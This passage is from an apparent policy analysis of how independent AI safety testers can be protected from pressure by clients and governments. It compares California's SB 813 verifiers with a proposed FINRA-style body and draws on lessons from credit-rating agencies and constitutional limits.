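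4. Each year the organisation reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding.
5. The agency can suspend or end the designation under procedures it has yet to write. They must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. The annual reports under the bill cover methods, not the results for particular models, so a failed test could stay private. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as Kalkar and colleagues report.

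### Who controls the tester

| Question | Hassabis's standards body | Verifier under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss it? | Not specified | The state agency can end its designation, and a client can hire another verifier |
| Who can instruct it? | Its federal overseer, to an unspecified extent | Nobody has an express power to, and the criteria require freedom from the client's control |
| May its staff refuse? | Not specified | No clause in the Act |
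| Who pays it? | Mostly the AI industry | The company it assesses may pay, at market rates |
| Who grants access to models? | The company at first, later the company as a condition of release | The company |

The law governing FINRA suggests what the provisions missing from Hassabis's proposal might look like. The SEC can remove a FINRA officer or director, but only after a hearing and for faults such as wilfully breaking securities law or failing to enforce it. This is close to for-cause removal, and it applies to people the president did not appoint. But the protection depends on the SEC commissioners who would decide the case, and the president can probably dismiss them.

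Under SB 813, the client may be a bigger threat to a verifier's independence than the state. A company can drop a strict verifier when the contract ends, without giving a reason. For a small verifier with three or four possible clients, losing one this way is much like at-will removal. The state needs some ground for ending a designation, but a hostile official could stretch one of the factors the agency must consider, which is conduct that "reasonably calls into question" a verifier's competence. The governor can dismiss the head of the agency at will.

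The federal law on refusing illegal orders protects only federal employees, so it would not help an engineer at a private verifier. California's labour code covers private employees. It might protect an engineer who refused to falsify a result, if falsifying it would break the law, but not one who refused to run an easier test that the client preferred. A legislature could fix part of this by letting testers sign their own results and forbidding verifiers to punish anyone who refuses to alter a result.

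### What happened to credit ratings

Both designs let AI companies pay for their own testing. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to buy the ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

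The change in who paid seems to have affected the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared how the two agencies rated the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

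Competition did not solve the problem. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. This counts against Freedman's expectation that competition will favour the testers that are best at finding risks. Clients choose their testers, and a developer with a release date may prefer one that is likely to grant a quick pass.

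SB 813 partly addresses this by barring verifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result. But a verifier that keeps failing models can still lose the next contract.

The comparison is less damaging to a FINRA-style body, because a developer could not switch to a more lenient one. Industry would still influence it through the budget and the board. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' conflicts of interest can change over time. They propose using only non-industry money to define what counts as safe, letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and having public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations.

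Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing who audits them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to industrial plants at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those hired by the plants, and the plants they audited then polluted less. An AI law could likewise require developers to pay a levy that funds verifiers, who would be assigned by lot. There would be few verifiers to choose from at first, because few people are qualified. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that evaluate AI, point out that many current evaluators also share professional and social circles with the developers' staff.

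### Getting to see the model

Even a verifier with ideal funding can test only what the company lets it see. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like an employee's, but Kalkar and colleagues report later tensions over publishing the findings. In November, ten AI companies pledged to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

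The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would have companies commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw one or the other. The access would include models that companies use only internally. Kalkar and colleagues would have the verifier record a test plan before testing starts, listing the evidence it needs. The body that designates verifiers would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the company objected.

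They would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If a release requires a pass, a company then gains nothing by holding back information, but under a voluntary scheme such as SB 813, it can release without one.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. FINRA enforces federal law, but its officials were not appointed in either of these ways. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, so his article is an advocate's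 case rather than a statement of settled law.

Freedman replies that private testers would only measure, as financial auditors and product-safety laboratories do, while the government would keep every coercive decision. This answer works well for a voluntary test but poorly for the last stage of Hassabis's plan, because a test that keeps a model off the market is itself coercive.

Congress could meet the objection by having a federal agency review each failing test result before it took effect. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Federal review would make the scheme easier to defend in court, but it would also make it easier for the White House to influence, because the president could dismiss the head of the reviewing agency.

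The Appointments Clause does not bind the states, so California could give its verifiers real power without raising this problem, subject to its own constitution and any federal law that overrides state rules on AI.

### When the government ignores a finding

Even when safety testing is done outside government, a government that is free to ignore the results can still give in to a company that asks it to ignore them. Japan's former nuclear safety agency already knew about the tsunami risk at Fukushima, so better measurement would not have made it act, although making the risk public might have.

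Freedman answers that others could act on the finding. If the White House did nothing about a failed test, a state attorney general might sue, or a congressional committee might call the company's chief executive to testify. This argument is persuasive when the result is public and someone else has the power to respond. It would be less persuasive if Congress suspended state laws on frontier models, as the draft federal bill of June 2026 proposed.

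The law can also make it harder to ignore a test result. It could require a named official to publish a reasoned response to every failed test within, say, two weeks. It could also suspend the release until that official responds, so that the official's inaction would not help the company.

### The telephone call when the result is public

Even if an accredited private verifier finds that a model fails the statutory threshold and publishes the result, the minister's office may still want the model on the market within days.

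The caller can no longer ask anyone to hide the failure, and threatening the engineer who ran the test would achieve little. The minister does not employ the engineer, and reporters would ask why if the verifier suddenly withdrew its finding.

The call goes instead to the official who decides on the release, who is still inside government and needs the same protections as before. The caller might ask for a waiver, or ask the regulator to accept a pass from a more lenient verifier. These requests are now riskier, because everyone can compare the decision with the published result. In the incentive model, publication would deter the minister in the same way as a written-directive rule, by raising the chance of exposure until the call is no longer worthwhile.

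She may call the accreditor instead. Suppose a threat to the verifier's designation is worth 6 units to her because it will make other verifiers more hesitant to fail models in future. Few people watch accreditation decisions, so the chance of exposure is still 5% and the expected penalty is 5 units. With these invented numbers, she gains by calling the accreditor even though she would not gain by calling about the release.

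The accreditor therefore needs protection that SB 813 does not provide. Its head could have a fixed term and protected tenure, which a state can grant more easily than Congress can. The accreditor should have to give a verifier written reasons and a hearing before ending its designation. It should also have to record every outside contact about a verifier. Its staff need the right to refuse illegal orders as much as testers do.

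All of this assumes that the verifier publishes the result. Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement of the overall result of every evaluation. The full report, including confidential details, would go to the company and the body that oversees verifiers, and also to the relevant regulator or court if the company had to correct something. SB 813 has no such requirement. If a model failed, the company could use a confidentiality clause in its contract with the verifier to keep the result secret and release the model days later, without the minister's office having to intervene.
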